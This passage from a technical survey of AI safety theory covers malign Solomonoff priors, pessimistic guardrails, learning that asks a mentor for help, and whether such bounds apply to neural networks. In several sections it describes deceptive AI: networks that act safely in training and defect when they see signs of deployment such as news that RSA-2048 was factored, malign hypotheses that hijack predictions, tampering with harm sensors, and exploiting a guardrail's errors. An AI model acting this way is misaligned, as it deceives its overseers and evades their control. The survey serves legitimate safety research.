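| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They choose to output important data from other worlds | 15 | 8–35 |
| They choose to mislead in the end | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Malign program, total** | **96, later 81** | |
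| **Program that searches for important data directly** | **30** | 18–100 |

The ranges are wide, although he gave each only a 50% chance of containing the best guess he would reach after an hour's work. On these figures the honest program is 66 bits shorter, or 51 after the revision, so malign programs of this kind would have less than a trillionth of its weight.

Christiano's main correction concerned the first three rows. If a programmer may write a direct search for important data, an equally direct program could search many worlds for whatever signal their inhabitants would build to attract such a search. He thought it extremely likely that the second search was shorter, because "important for someone's decision" is one specific and rather complicated property, whereas the inhabitants can use any conspicuous pattern that is easy to specify. Cohen objected that the program would also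 have to combine several signals and convert them from physical form into digits. His very preliminary guess was that the lengths of the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

The last two rows of the malign column add up to 20 bits, which is equivalent to one civilization in a million trying to mislead anyone. Christiano found that surprisingly low, but "not totally indefensible".

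These corrections are large enough to remove Cohen's margin. If a search for signals takes between 15 and 45 bits, and the 20 bits for the beings' choices remain, the honest program is still ahead by 5 to 35 bits. If nearly every civilization joins in, those 20 bits mostly disappear, and g could be anything from −15 to 15. A g of 15 would mean a ratio of about 33,000. Answering that many questions would be a heavy burden for an operator, but the ratio is far below $2^{100}$. Christiano thought the calculation came out overwhelmingly in the beings' favour, but he did not offer a table of his own.

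*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* reaches a similarly inconclusive result by a different argument. It calls our world Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria, and starts from a calculation by Wei Dai. If both worlds have the same physical laws, the bits needed to specify those laws cancel. The remaining description of each world consists of its starting conditions and a pointer, which picks out the planet where the prediction happens in Predictoria and one of the simulations in Adversaria. These descriptions could be about equally long, but a civilization that runs a trillion simulations has a trillion such hypotheses, which gives Adversaria a 40-bit advantage.

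The essay then reduces the question to whether a pointer to our planet takes more bits than Adversaria's physics. Most of the pointer adds no bits to the Adversaria hypothesis, because Adversaria's inhabitants look only at planets with decision makers, while a direct description of our world has to include those bits. The essay leaves open which is longer, but argues that the pointer can't be much longer than the physics. Adversaria's physics produces intelligent life everywhere, so given that physics, intelligence can be described in a few more bits, and this makes our planet easy to point to. According to the essay, the malign argument also requires Adversaria to be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have a great deal of spare computing power, and be full of beings who care about influencing other mathematical universes. The hypothesis also weakens with time. A program can't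 specify many moments in few bits, so moments at which Adversaria might plausibly intervene become rarer, and each one that passes without intervention is evidence against the hypothesis. This process is slow, and the hypothesis could remain a concern for many years. The essay concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### Kosoy's prior with a separate budget for bridge rules

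Kosoy first thought that a large ratio m/w would be harmless, reasoning that it is large only if the laws of our universe become much shorter when described as part of a malign simulation. In that case, the evidence implies that we almost certainly live in such a simulation, and we have bigger problems than AI, partly because the simulators will presumably switch everything off when the attack is over.

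Christiano doubted that a predictor's best hypothesis had to be a good guide to reality in this way. An efficient predictor would attend to whatever matters for its forecasts, but that doesn't mean the universe was built around those things. Kosoy's argument also required the prior that designers write down to match their real beliefs very closely. Kosoy at first resisted, pointing out that a simulation hypothesis could shorten the description of our physics only by explaining something about it, such as the values of physical constants, which would be an amazing coincidence if we weren't in a simulation. She later conceded that the saving doesn't have to come from the laws of physics. A malign simulation can explain why the AI is in a place so suitable for an attack, and that shortens the bridge rule.

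She illustrated the point with a fable in her review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. A being of enormous intelligence wakes up with no memories in a circle of chalk, and seven wizards beg it to save their world. It soon understands that world's physics, but the physics doesn't explain why the being is the one in the circle and not a wizard, a milkmaid or a clump of seawater. The hypothesis that someone is simulating the world for the being's sake does explain this, so the being sets out to please the simulators.

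Kosoy concluded that any powerful system would be vulnerable to this if it preferred simple explanations, described the world only through its own observations, and could reason about other universes. A commenter suggested that such a system should stop and ask whenever its motives conflicted. Kosoy replied that if it stopped for every small conflict, it would always be stopping, and if it had a margin, the malign hypotheses would exceed it, because they explain so many bits that the correct hypothesis leaves unexplained.

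Her remedy, which she had sketched when she conceded the point to Christiano, is a prior with a separate allowance for the bridge rule. One can think of it as drawing a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior to serve as the physics.
2. Draw a number n, with probability proportional to $n^{-1-\alpha}$, where α here is a small positive number and has nothing to do with the caution parameter.
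3. Draw at random a finite automaton with n states. This is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and has no memory beyond its current state.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton. What comes out is the predicted data.

Large automata are common under this rule. With α at 0.1, about one in four has more than a million states. The description of the physics still has to be short, but the bridge rule, which links the physics to observations, may be long and messy as long as it is easy to compute. Kosoy argued that since every hypothesis is allowed a long bridge rule, a malign simulation no longer gains much by having a short one. She hoped to prove that under such a prior, two agents in the same universe with about the same information would end up with similar beliefs, wherever they were.

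Christiano had considered a very similar idea and found that giant universes were a problem for it. The physics could be a short program that runs every possible program, and the bridge rule could then use its allowance to pick out any of the results. Kosoy answered that using the allowance this way makes the hypothesis much less likely. To pick out a program of 20 bits, the automaton needs about 20 states connected in a particular way. In a random automaton with 1,000 states, the probability of that is about $1{,}000^{-20}$, or $10^{-60}$, whereas the universal prior gives the same program a weight of about one in a million.

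Christiano worried more broadly that an attacker could exploit any flaw in the prior that the designers overlooked. Besides the bridge rule, these flaws include the designers' choice of language and the fact that the prior doesn't take into account which predictions are important. Kosoy thought that many such flaws would do no harm even if nobody fixed them. If a prior wrongly favours some type of universe, the attackers it promotes will have evolved in universes of that type. They will tend to share the bias, and will target other universes of the same type instead of ours. Christiano preferred a system that could notice any improvement to its prior that an attacker inside one of its hypotheses could notice, so that nobody had to find all the flaws in advance. He didn't have an algorithm for this, and Kosoy's theorem is also still unproved.

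### Can they compute what they would exploit?

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection. No computer can compute the universal prior. The beings in Christiano's argument live inside a program, so they can't compute it either, and they can't simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can find worlds where people use some practical substitute. But anyone who needs an answer in a limited time will choose a substitute that favours fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies before producing the relevant output is extremely slow. The beings can therefore influence the universal prior but not the substitutes that people actually use.

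The simulators face a further difficulty if the predictor takes their own world into account. Their simulation then contains a copy of them and runs slower than they do, so it falls further and further behind. By the time it shows them which of their actions the predictor read, they have already taken those actions.

One reply was that the beings don't need an exact simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what impresses the officials without building a replica of the government, and a chess program that can't follow every line of play can still play quite well by treating distant moves as random. Nostalgebraist answered that a small approximation can have a large effect. For example, an engineer who leaves out the very thin layer of air next to a wing will get the forces on the wing badly wrong. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could show whether the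 beings' approximations would be good enough. One participant thought that the thought experiment was confused, rather than that the argument was wrong, because the answer depends on how someone came to have an uncomputable prior.

For an imitator at a dam, the objection weakens the argument in its original form, since the imitator's designers would have to use a computable class of hypotheses. But that class may still be unsafe. Hubinger has argued that even a prior that penalizes slow programs may favour malign ones. A program might solve its task by searching for a neural network and then running it. Finding an efficient network could take longer than finding a wasteful one, so the program with the shortest total running time may contain a network with computation to spare, which the network could use to pursue goals of its own.

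In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, someone proposed a cut-off version of Solomonoff's method that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. The commenter trusted it because it has the usual guarantee that its total error exceeds that of any efficient predictor in the class by at most that predictor's description length in bits. Another commenter replied that a program with goals could wait as long as it liked before making the one false prediction that served its goals, and offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how an error bound could rule such programs out.

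### What could narrow the estimates

To trust Kosoy's voting rule, designers need a lower limit on w and an upper limit on m. They can get the lower limit by finding a short program that predicts the operator faithfully, since the shortest such program is no longer than the one they found. The upper limit is much harder to get, because finding a short malign program only gives a lower limit on m, and no search can show in general that no shorter one exists. An estimate of m therefore has to come from theory about what short programs tend to contain.

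In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes a field of study for this, which she calls metacosmology. It would study which simple mathematical laws produce universes with intelligent life, what the minds there tend to want, and what resources their civilizations have. Good answers would bear directly on the estimates in Cohen's table. A survey of small cellular automata might yield a figure to replace the 18 bits for the appearance of beings with goals, though nobody has yet seen intelligent life arise in one. The 20 bits for the beings' choices depend on their motives, and our own civilization is the only evidence we have about those.

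For models as large as Christiano's trillion bits, measuring the total lengths is hopeless, because the overhead of even the best compression methods would hide a gap of 100 bits. Measuring the difference directly might be easier. Researchers could start with one model, train one copy to imitate a person faithfully and another to do so except on a rare signal, and compare how many bits it takes to describe each change. The result would apply to the malign behaviour they had deliberately trained in, but it would be little evidence about a recipe, such as the one in Christiano's reply to Cohen, that produces an agent with its own reasons to deceive.

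## Later guarantees on the chance of harm and on asking a mentor

### The most pessimistic member of the committee

A program can refuse to act when a plausible hypothesis predicts disaster, even if it can't tell whether malign hypotheses outweigh the correct one. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) analyze what such refusals can guarantee. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. A majority vote on whether an action is safe may overrule that member. But if the committee uses the highest estimate of harm from any member, its estimate can never be lower than the correct one.

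Hypotheses aren't equally plausible, and someone can always write down one that predicts disaster, so a guardrail needs a rule for ignoring some predictions of harm. Each hypothesis gives every action a probability of harm. The guardrail computes a cautious estimate from these probabilities and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold C.

One of their theorems assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single distribution. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the harm probability from the hypothesis with the highest product. From some round on, this estimate is never too low, because the correct hypothesis eventually has more weight than any rival, and a rival can then have the highest product only by predicting a higher probability of harm.

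But the theorem doesn't specify when that round will come. Suppose a rival hypothesis has 2/3 of the weight and predicts harm with probability 0.4, while the correct hypothesis has 1/3 and predicts it with probability 0.7. Multiplying weight by probability gives 0.27 for the rival and 0.23 for the correct hypothesis, so the guardrail uses 0.4, which is too low. If the two hypotheses differ only when the reservoir reaches a level it reaches once in ten years, the rival could keep the larger weight for a decade. Until that round, the theorem doesn't even guarantee that a catastrophe is unlikely.

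The theorem for dependent data matters more here because operators respond to what has already happened. Let f be the chance of failure that the designers accept, and let w be the prior weight of the correct hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − f, the posterior weight of that hypothesis never falls below f times w, however long the program runs. The proof uses the same betting argument that shows the correct hypothesis stays in the top set of Cohen's imitator.

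Bengio and colleagues also show that no higher floor holds in general. In a dam version of their example, the correct hypothesis gives the operator a 1 percent chance of opening the gate on the first day, and its only rival is certain that she will. If she does open it, the correct hypothesis drops to about a hundredth of its prior weight w, provided w was small. It never recovers, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions from the second day on.

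The floor leads to two limits on the chance of harm. Let $h_i$ be the probability of harm that hypothesis i gives to an action, and $w_t(i)$ its current posterior weight. With probability at least 1 − f, the correct probability of harm is always at most

$$\max_i \frac{w_t(i)\,h_i}{f\,w}.$$

The stronger limit is simply the highest $h_i$ in the top set, provided that the caution parameter α is below f times w.

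### When the guardrail blocks everything

With f at 0.01, the designers get the following numbers for a correct hypothesis of 20 bits and one of 1,000 bits. The last row assumes the correct hypothesis currently has half the total weight.

| | $w = 2^{-20}$ | $w = 2^{-1000}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Floor under the correct hypothesis's weight | $9.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{-304}$ |
| Predicted harm at which the weaker limit reaches 1, if one hypothesis has nearly all the weight | 1 in 105 million | 1 in $10^{303}$ |
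| Hypotheses that the top set may contain | 105 million | $10^{303}$ |
| Extra bits that a false warning can use and still block an action | 25 | 1,005 |

The second row shows that the weaker limit is nearly useless even after the program has learned everything. Suppose the correct hypothesis has 20 bits and nearly all the weight, and it gives an action a one-in-a-million chance of harm. The formula then limits the probability of harm to 105, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues point out this weakness and recommend the stronger limit, although they expect the top set to be much harder to approximate than the posterior.

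The stronger limit can't exceed 1, but it reaches 1 as soon as any hypothesis in the top set assigns probability 1 to harm. For example, a false hypothesis could match the correct one except for predicting with certainty that moving the gate in hour 5,000 floods the valley. Specifying this exception takes about 20 bits for the hour and perhaps 4 more for the rest. Until hour 5,000 the two hypotheses make the same predictions, so their relative weight doesn't change. If the correct hypothesis has half of the total weight, the false one has about $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is three times the floor. The false hypothesis is therefore in the top set, and the guardrail blocks moving the gate in hour 5,000.

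A simplicity prior contains a warning like this for every hour of the next century, so the guardrail never lets the program move the gate. Blocking an action also produces no evidence against the warning. If the hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, the exception can be 1,005 bits long, or about 125 letters of text. For almost any action, someone could write one sentence describing a disaster that follows from it.

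Designers could avoid this by using a class of hypotheses that can't express such exceptions, or by raising α, at the risk of excluding the correct hypothesis from the top set.

Even when the limit holds, it applies to one action at a time. If the guardrail approves T actions, the chance of at least one disaster can be as high as f + TC. If f is 1 percent and C is one in a million, this comes to about 1.9 percent for hourly decisions over a year. The theorem therefore shows that a catastrophe is unlikely over a limited period if C is small enough, but it doesn't rule one out.

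The top set offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one hypothesis defines "harm" as a flood in the valley, and another defines it as a flood report from the sensor. As long as the sensor works, no observation can separate them. If an agent cuts the sensor's cable before a flood, the later records favour the sensor hypothesis. But a small enough α very probably keeps both hypotheses in the top set until the first failure. If the correct hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to cut the cable.

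### Bandits that explode

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten binary features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count toward the reward. The agent knows the features but not the list, so it starts with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, one for each possible list. The reward for pulling an arm is the number of counted features it has, plus random noise with a variance of 1. The agent tends to pull the arms it expects to give the highest reward.

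The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a limit, roughly the average payout of the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, just as a company's profits can conflict with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm.

The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes for each setting. One uses the true probability of an explosion, which would not be available in practice, and another uses the average prediction of all the hypotheses. The other two come from the theorems for independent and dependent data.

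The cheating guardrail had almost no explosions when C was small, but many when C was 0.1. If every pull has a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one in 25 pulls is 93 percent. The averaging guardrail prevented all explosions at low thresholds but had frequent explosions at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

The performance of the top-set guardrail depended almost entirely on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, it rejected almost every arm, even with a permissive threshold, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like the averaging guardrail, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and more reward. The guardrail for independent data, whose assumptions don't hold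 here, was about as strict as the top-set guardrail with a low α.

When w is 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024, and a 99 percent guarantee requires an α of about 1/100,000. In a separate test with no guardrail, the top-set estimates were high enough more often than the theorem requires, even for large α, but these successes came mostly from fairly safe arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

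So the experiment doesn't show a setting at which pessimism clearly beats a plain average. It is also an easy case, since none of the 1,024 hypotheses can behave well for a while and then change.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems. The first is excessive caution, since they have no limit on how many harmless actions a guardrail will block. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour might help. The next three concern computation: estimating the posterior, finding the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis while the agent waits, and working with partial explanations instead of a complete theory of the world, which is too large to handle. The fifth is turning a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability. The sixth is that a trained estimator will make errors, which the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit.

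### An honest predictor as the guard

LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit that Bengio founded, has since developed the idea into a design for a whole system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed that the gate is safe" from "the gate is safe", so that the network treats what people say as evidence and doesn't learn to imitate them. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm with and without it, and withholds the answer if it would raise the odds too much.

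Bengio and colleagues' theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause harm above a set level even with the guardrail in place. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among randomly initialized networks, and nothing in the training objective directly favours them. The proof groups predictors by their distance from the posterior and uses the share of each group that is dangerous at initialization. This share has much the same role as m, the weight of the malign hypotheses, in Kosoy's voting rule. Bengio and colleagues argue that it is very small, but they haven't measured it.

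The theorem covers only harms that need many coordinated errors, so it doesn't cover the dam, where one wrong forecast in one critical hour is enough. It also measures safety against the posterior rather than the truth. If malign hypotheses have $2^{100}$ times the weight of the correct one, even a perfectly honest predictor will report the malign forecast. This guardrail would then approve the action, because it relies on the committee's average rather than its most pessimistic member. Bengio and colleagues leave such failures of the posterior outside their guarantee, along with misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If its assumptions about training hold, the theorem makes one source of catastrophe unlikely, but it doesn't rule out any source completely.

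### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use a posterior over hypotheses about the world. In each round, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. They multiply the payoffs because the product is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

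Adding up payoffs hides how the risk of harm accumulates. If a program has a 99.99 percent chance of getting through each hour safely, its average payoff looks excellent, but its chance of getting through all 8,760 hours of a year safely is only 42 percent.

Regret here is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the agent's. A regret of 0.01 means the agent is about 99 percent as likely to survive as the mentor. Ordinary online learning only requires the average regret per round to go to zero, which still allows any number of disasters. Plaut and colleagues require total regret to go to zero as the planned number of rounds, T, increases. The agent never sees the payoffs, because nobody can observe the probability of a disaster that didn't happen.

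The first theorem is negative. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section. A separate coin toss decides which action is safe in each section, so asking the mentor about one section reveals nothing about the others.

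With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 100 questions, the agent asks nothing in at least 9,900 sections. It has to guess there, and is wrong about half the time. If the dangerous action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the risks from about half a million wrong guesses sum to 12.5. The agent's chance of survival is then about $e^{-12.5}$, or 1 in 270,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived.

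If an agent's questions become a vanishing share of all rounds, Plaut and colleagues can choose the number of sections so that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe eventually. In the example, the mentor's policy is one of $2^{10{,}000}$ equally likely policies, so its prior weight w is $2^{-10{,}000}$. Asking one question in each of the 10,000 sections would identify it. But as T grows, the number of sections in the construction always exceeds the number of questions the agent asks.

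### Acting only where the mentor has acted nearby

Their positive theorem needs two further conditions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an ordinary online learner could learn. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the best achievable mistake bound, or a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its policies can label in every possible combination. If only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any small region.

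The other condition, local generalization, is that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as what she would choose there. If the situations are a distance r apart, copying her earlier action adds at most L times r to the chance of a catastrophe, for some constant L. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a doctor ignores a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray, so it is probably also safe to ignore a 3.1-millimetre spot with the same density and location.

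In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It chooses a policy from the class at random, in proportion to weights that fall when a policy disagrees with the mentor's answers. This policy proposes an action.
2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor anyway and updates the weights.
3. It looks for the nearest earlier unfamiliar input on which the mentor took the proposed action. If that input is more than a distance r away, it asks her what to do.
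4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, unless it has already asked.

If Switch were one of the policies, the program wouldn't open the gate in hour 1,000, even if Switch had nearly all the weight. It would look for a similar situation in which the operator had opened the gate, find none and ask her. A malign policy can only make the program do something that she has already done in a similar situation. The earlier bounds needed the correct hypothesis to have enough weight to contradict the malign ones, but here the comparison with past inputs blocks the action whatever the weights are.

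The proof multiplies two quantities. For a finite class of |Π| policies, inputs with n measurements and a mentor who never causes a catastrophe, the agent's total chance of causing one is at most

$$\underbrace{T r^n \ln|\Pi|}_{\text{expected mistakes}} \;\times\; \underbrace{L\,r}_{\text{most that each can add}}.$$

If all the policies start with equal weight, |Π| is 1/w, so the formula still contains $\ln(1/w)$. For infinite classes, the dimension times a logarithm replaces this term. Under the earlier mistake bounds, each mistake could flood a town. Here, designers can reduce the harm from each mistake by choosing a smaller r, but a smaller r requires more questions to the mentor.

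The mentor must also be competent, because the theorem compares the agent only with her. If she has a 5 percent chance of flooding the valley, the agent may have one too. Plaut and colleagues argue that if an application has no almost perfectly safe mentor, perhaps people should avoid it.

The theorem guarantees that even a single catastrophe is unlikely over the whole period, though still possible. This is much better than a guarantee that catastrophes are rare on average. The total added risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor a question also both go to zero as T increases.

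### How long the horizon must be

The risk doesn't fall while the program runs, since every action can only add to it. The designers choose T in advance and set r to match. In the theorem, r is $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$, and the limit on the chance of a catastrophe becomes

$$\frac{L \ln|\Pi|}{T^{1/(2n+1)}}.$$

Suppose the operator opens the gate at one of 1,024 equally likely marks, so $\ln|\Pi|$ is 6.93. Each measurement runs from 0 to 1, and L is 1, so copying what she did at a level 0.01 away adds at most a 1 percent chance of a flood. In the table, the class stays at 1,024 policies while the number of measurements grows.

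| Measurements per input (n) | Decisions before the limit is below 1 | Decisions before it is below 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 333 | 330 million |
| 2 | 16,000 | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 10 | $4.5 \times 10^{17}$ | $4.5 \times 10^{59}$ |
| 100 | $10^{169}$ | $10^{571}$ |

At one decision a second, with one measurement, the designers would have to plan for more than ten years to get the limit down to 1 percent. With ten measurements, it would take 14 billion years for the limit to become informative. Doubling L multiplies every entry in the row for n by $2^{2n+1}$.

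These bounds grow steeply with the number of measurements, rather than with the description length as the earlier bounds did. A class of $2^{1000}$ policies would multiply the entries in the first row by only a million, whereas a bound proportional to 1/w would grow by a factor of $2^{990}$. But the bounds would still be very large for a camera image, which has thousands of measurements rather than one or two.

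Designers can limit the danger of a shorter horizon by choosing a smaller r and letting the program ask more often. For one measurement and a year of hourly decisions, a 1 percent limit requires an r of 0.0004. Questions asked at random then take up 53 percent of the hours, not counting any questions about unfamiliar inputs. At the horizons in the last column, the random questions take up one round in 26, whatever the number of measurements. The questions about unfamiliar inputs are harder to limit. With ten measurements, the proven limit on them is higher than the total number of rounds, even if all the inputs lie within a distance of 1 of each other.

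For a single measurement, Plaut and colleagues have an algorithm that asks fewer questions. It divides the range of inputs into small intervals and asks once in each interval that comes up. After an interval has been in use for a certain number of rounds, the algorithm splits it in half and makes sure it has an answer for each half. For an operator with a single opening mark, limiting the chance of catastrophe to 1 percent takes at most $100\sqrt{T}$ questions, again with L at 1. This is fewer than T once there are more than 10,000 decisions, or about 14 months at one an hour. Over a century of hourly decisions, the program asks at most 94,000 questions, or about one every nine hours.

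This result holds even if the mark can be any number between 0 and 1. If every number is equally likely, the correct one has a prior weight of zero, so the earlier bounds guarantee nothing. The class also has an infinite Littlestone dimension, so an adversary could force an ordinary learner to make mistakes forever. Similarity avoids both problems because a program that is slightly wrong about the mark errs only near it, where the two actions are almost equally safe.

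But that may not be true of a real dam, where the water might stay behind the wall at one level and run over it a centimetre higher. Plaut and colleagues reply that these two levels would not count as similar in a good description of the inputs. The program needs a reliable way to find the nearest relevant input, but it doesn't need the full description or the value of L. They also prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for a class with a finite VC dimension and well-spread inputs.

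The theorem still assumes realizability, so the mentor's policy must be in the class. That policy must also be a fixed rule, which rules out the travel agent who answers partly at random. The general algorithm also has to update a weight for every policy, or for every member of a large set that approximates the class. This is impossible for a class of $2^{1000}$ policies, even though the formula for risk allows a class that large.

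### Earning a reward in a world with traps

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may accomplish nothing else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to an agent that must also earn rewards. In this setting, each action affects the next state, some changes are permanent, and there can be infinitely many possible states.

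These later guarantees compare two separate runs from the same starting state, one with the agent in charge and one with the mentor. If the agent floods the valley in hour 1,000, the mentor in the other run continues to collect rewards in an intact valley, so the agent's regret includes the loss in every later hour. This corrects the weakness in the guarantees that Christiano described, which count only one hour's loss for the flood.

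Plaut and colleagues reach their result in three steps. They start with an ordinary learner that sees the right answer in every round, and convert it into one that asks at random and learns only from those answers. If it asks in one round out of ten, the limit on its mistakes becomes ten times as large. They then add the rule about unfamiliar inputs, which limits the harm from each mistake. Finally, without changing the algorithm, they prove that if rewards are between 0 and 1 and its total added risk of catastrophe is at most R over T rounds, it earns at most (T + 1)R less than the mentor.

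That step works because the agent never sees a payoff, so its behaviour can't depend on which event counts as a catastrophe. One run therefore satisfies the limit for every suitable definition of catastrophe, including entering any set of states that the mentor would have avoided. As a result, the agent's states and rewards stay statistically close to the mentor's.

Apart from logarithms and constants, the regret and the number of questions both grow in proportion to

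$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The exponent is 3/4 with one measurement, about 0.95 with ten, and about 0.995 with 100. Plaut and colleagues call these rates "only barely sublinear" when n is large.

If the class has Littlestone dimension d, the average reward lost per round is at most about $dL/T^{1/(2n+2)}$ after T rounds. For the 1,024 marks, d is 10. With L = 1 and one measurement (n = 1), the bound takes 10,000 rounds to fall to 1, which is the most that can be lost in a round, and a trillion rounds to reach 1 percent. With ten measurements, it takes $10^{22}$ and $10^{66}$ rounds to reach the same levels.

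A limit on lost reward doesn't by itself make a catastrophe unlikely. Over a trillion rounds, an average loss of 1 percent comes to ten billion units, so the agent could be certain to flood the valley with ten billion rounds left and still stay within the limit. Earlier floods would lose too much reward to be likely. But the separate limit on the added risk of catastrophe applies to the same agent. Over a trillion rounds with one measurement, that limit is about 1 percent, which makes a late flood unlikely but not impossible.

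The agent in Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* can eventually outperform its advisor, while Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent will do nearly as well as its mentor. But their guarantee holds even if the mentor is imperfect and the agent faces a state it has never seen in every round.

Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that a set of earlier demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space of situations. They would also like agents to learn caution from nonfatal accidents, as a person might after a bad case of food poisoning.

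They consider the assumption that distance is measured perfectly a serious limitation, because it requires a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. Suppose the operator opened the gate last month at almost exactly today's water level, but today there are children on the riverbank. If the detector gives too little weight to that part of the camera image, the program will treat the situation as familiar and open the gate without asking.

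## Whether the bounds apply to trained neural networks

The learners in the theorems so far keep a collection of hypotheses or policies and shift weight among them as evidence comes in. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, keeps only one candidate. It starts with random parameters and repeatedly changes them slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. If the resulting network behaves like Switch, there is no copy of Shut to compare it with in hour 1,000.

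### Picking the easiest network to find

Hubinger made this objection in the comments under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He first complained that Cohen had assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew that complaint when he understood that Bayes' rule stood for the training process, which chooses among models that may have goals of their own. But, like Christiano, he thought that real training resembles picking the top hypothesis under some kind of simplicity prior. Cohen's imitator is safe because a correct hypothesis in the top set can block any action. Hubinger argued that the existence of a correct network elsewhere is "cold comfort" if a deceptive one is easier for the search to find.

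Gradient descent may not even meet the bound for a top-hypothesis predictor. After an error, that predictor switches to the best surviving hypothesis, however different it is from the last one. Gradient descent moves only to a slightly better network nearby, and the network stops changing when training ends.

Kosoy saw no sharp line between Bayesian learners and networks trained by gradient descent. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate Bayesian inference, in the sense that it needs only a reasonable amount of data relative to some rich prior. Someone would still have to prove this for gradient descent and then add a rule for asking when confidence is low. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but doubted that the error bounds would apply to it.

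Cohen took the lack of error bounds as a reason to look at other designs, such as gated linear networks, which do have them. He also doubted that human-level intelligence could ever come from a search that finds one easy model and stops, because people consider several hypotheses even to work out what someone meant, and then ask a clarifying question. Hubinger replied that gradient descent only has to find a network that reasons like this, much as evolution found human beings. If he is right, a trained network may well weigh many hypotheses internally, but its designers have no list of the hypotheses' weights to which they could apply α.

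### Training a network to abstain

Kosoy suggested several substitutes for the top set. Designers could train a population of networks from different random starting points and check whether they agree. They could estimate confidence from the mathematical approximation that treats a very wide network as a Gaussian process. Or they could train one network, on a huge variety of synthetic worlds, to recognize when it should ask. For the last idea she sketched a reward. If the network gives outcome i a probability of $p_i$ and the true probability is $q_i$, it earns

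$$1-(1-\delta)\,\max_i \frac{p_i+\varepsilon}{q_i+\varepsilon},$$

where δ and ε are small numbers that the designers choose. It earns 0 if it asks.

With δ at 0.1 and ε at 0.01, the reward for a confident forecast of the operator's choice is 0.1 if the forecast is correct and −89.9 if it is wrong. A network that maximizes this reward therefore makes a confident forecast only if its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 900. In hour 1,000, Switch has a probability of 1/3, so the network asks. Kosoy said this formula was probably not quite right, but that something like it might work.

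Hubinger answered that training a network on a reward doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue it. A deceptive network could earn the maximum reward in every synthetic world while waiting for evidence that it had reached the real one. Text from the internet would provide such evidence, for example the current year or news that someone had factored RSA-2048, a number that nobody has yet factored.

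Kosoy replied that if the real world is a draw from the same prior as the synthetic ones, no evidence can tell them apart. Running the network in n synthetic worlds, each for as long as the deployment will last, would then bring the chance of failure down to about 1/n. She called this prohibitively expensive, though not exponentially so. (A one-in-a-million risk would take about a million simulated lifetimes of the dam.)

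She also argued that a network that deliberately makes a false prediction must contain the knowledge that the prediction is false, so a training process able to produce that network could also produce one that uses this knowledge to abstain. Hubinger thought the second network would be much harder to find because its goal takes longer to specify. They eventually agreed that much depends on realizability, and Hubinger seriously questioned whether that assumption holds in practice.

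### Ensembles that make the same mistakes

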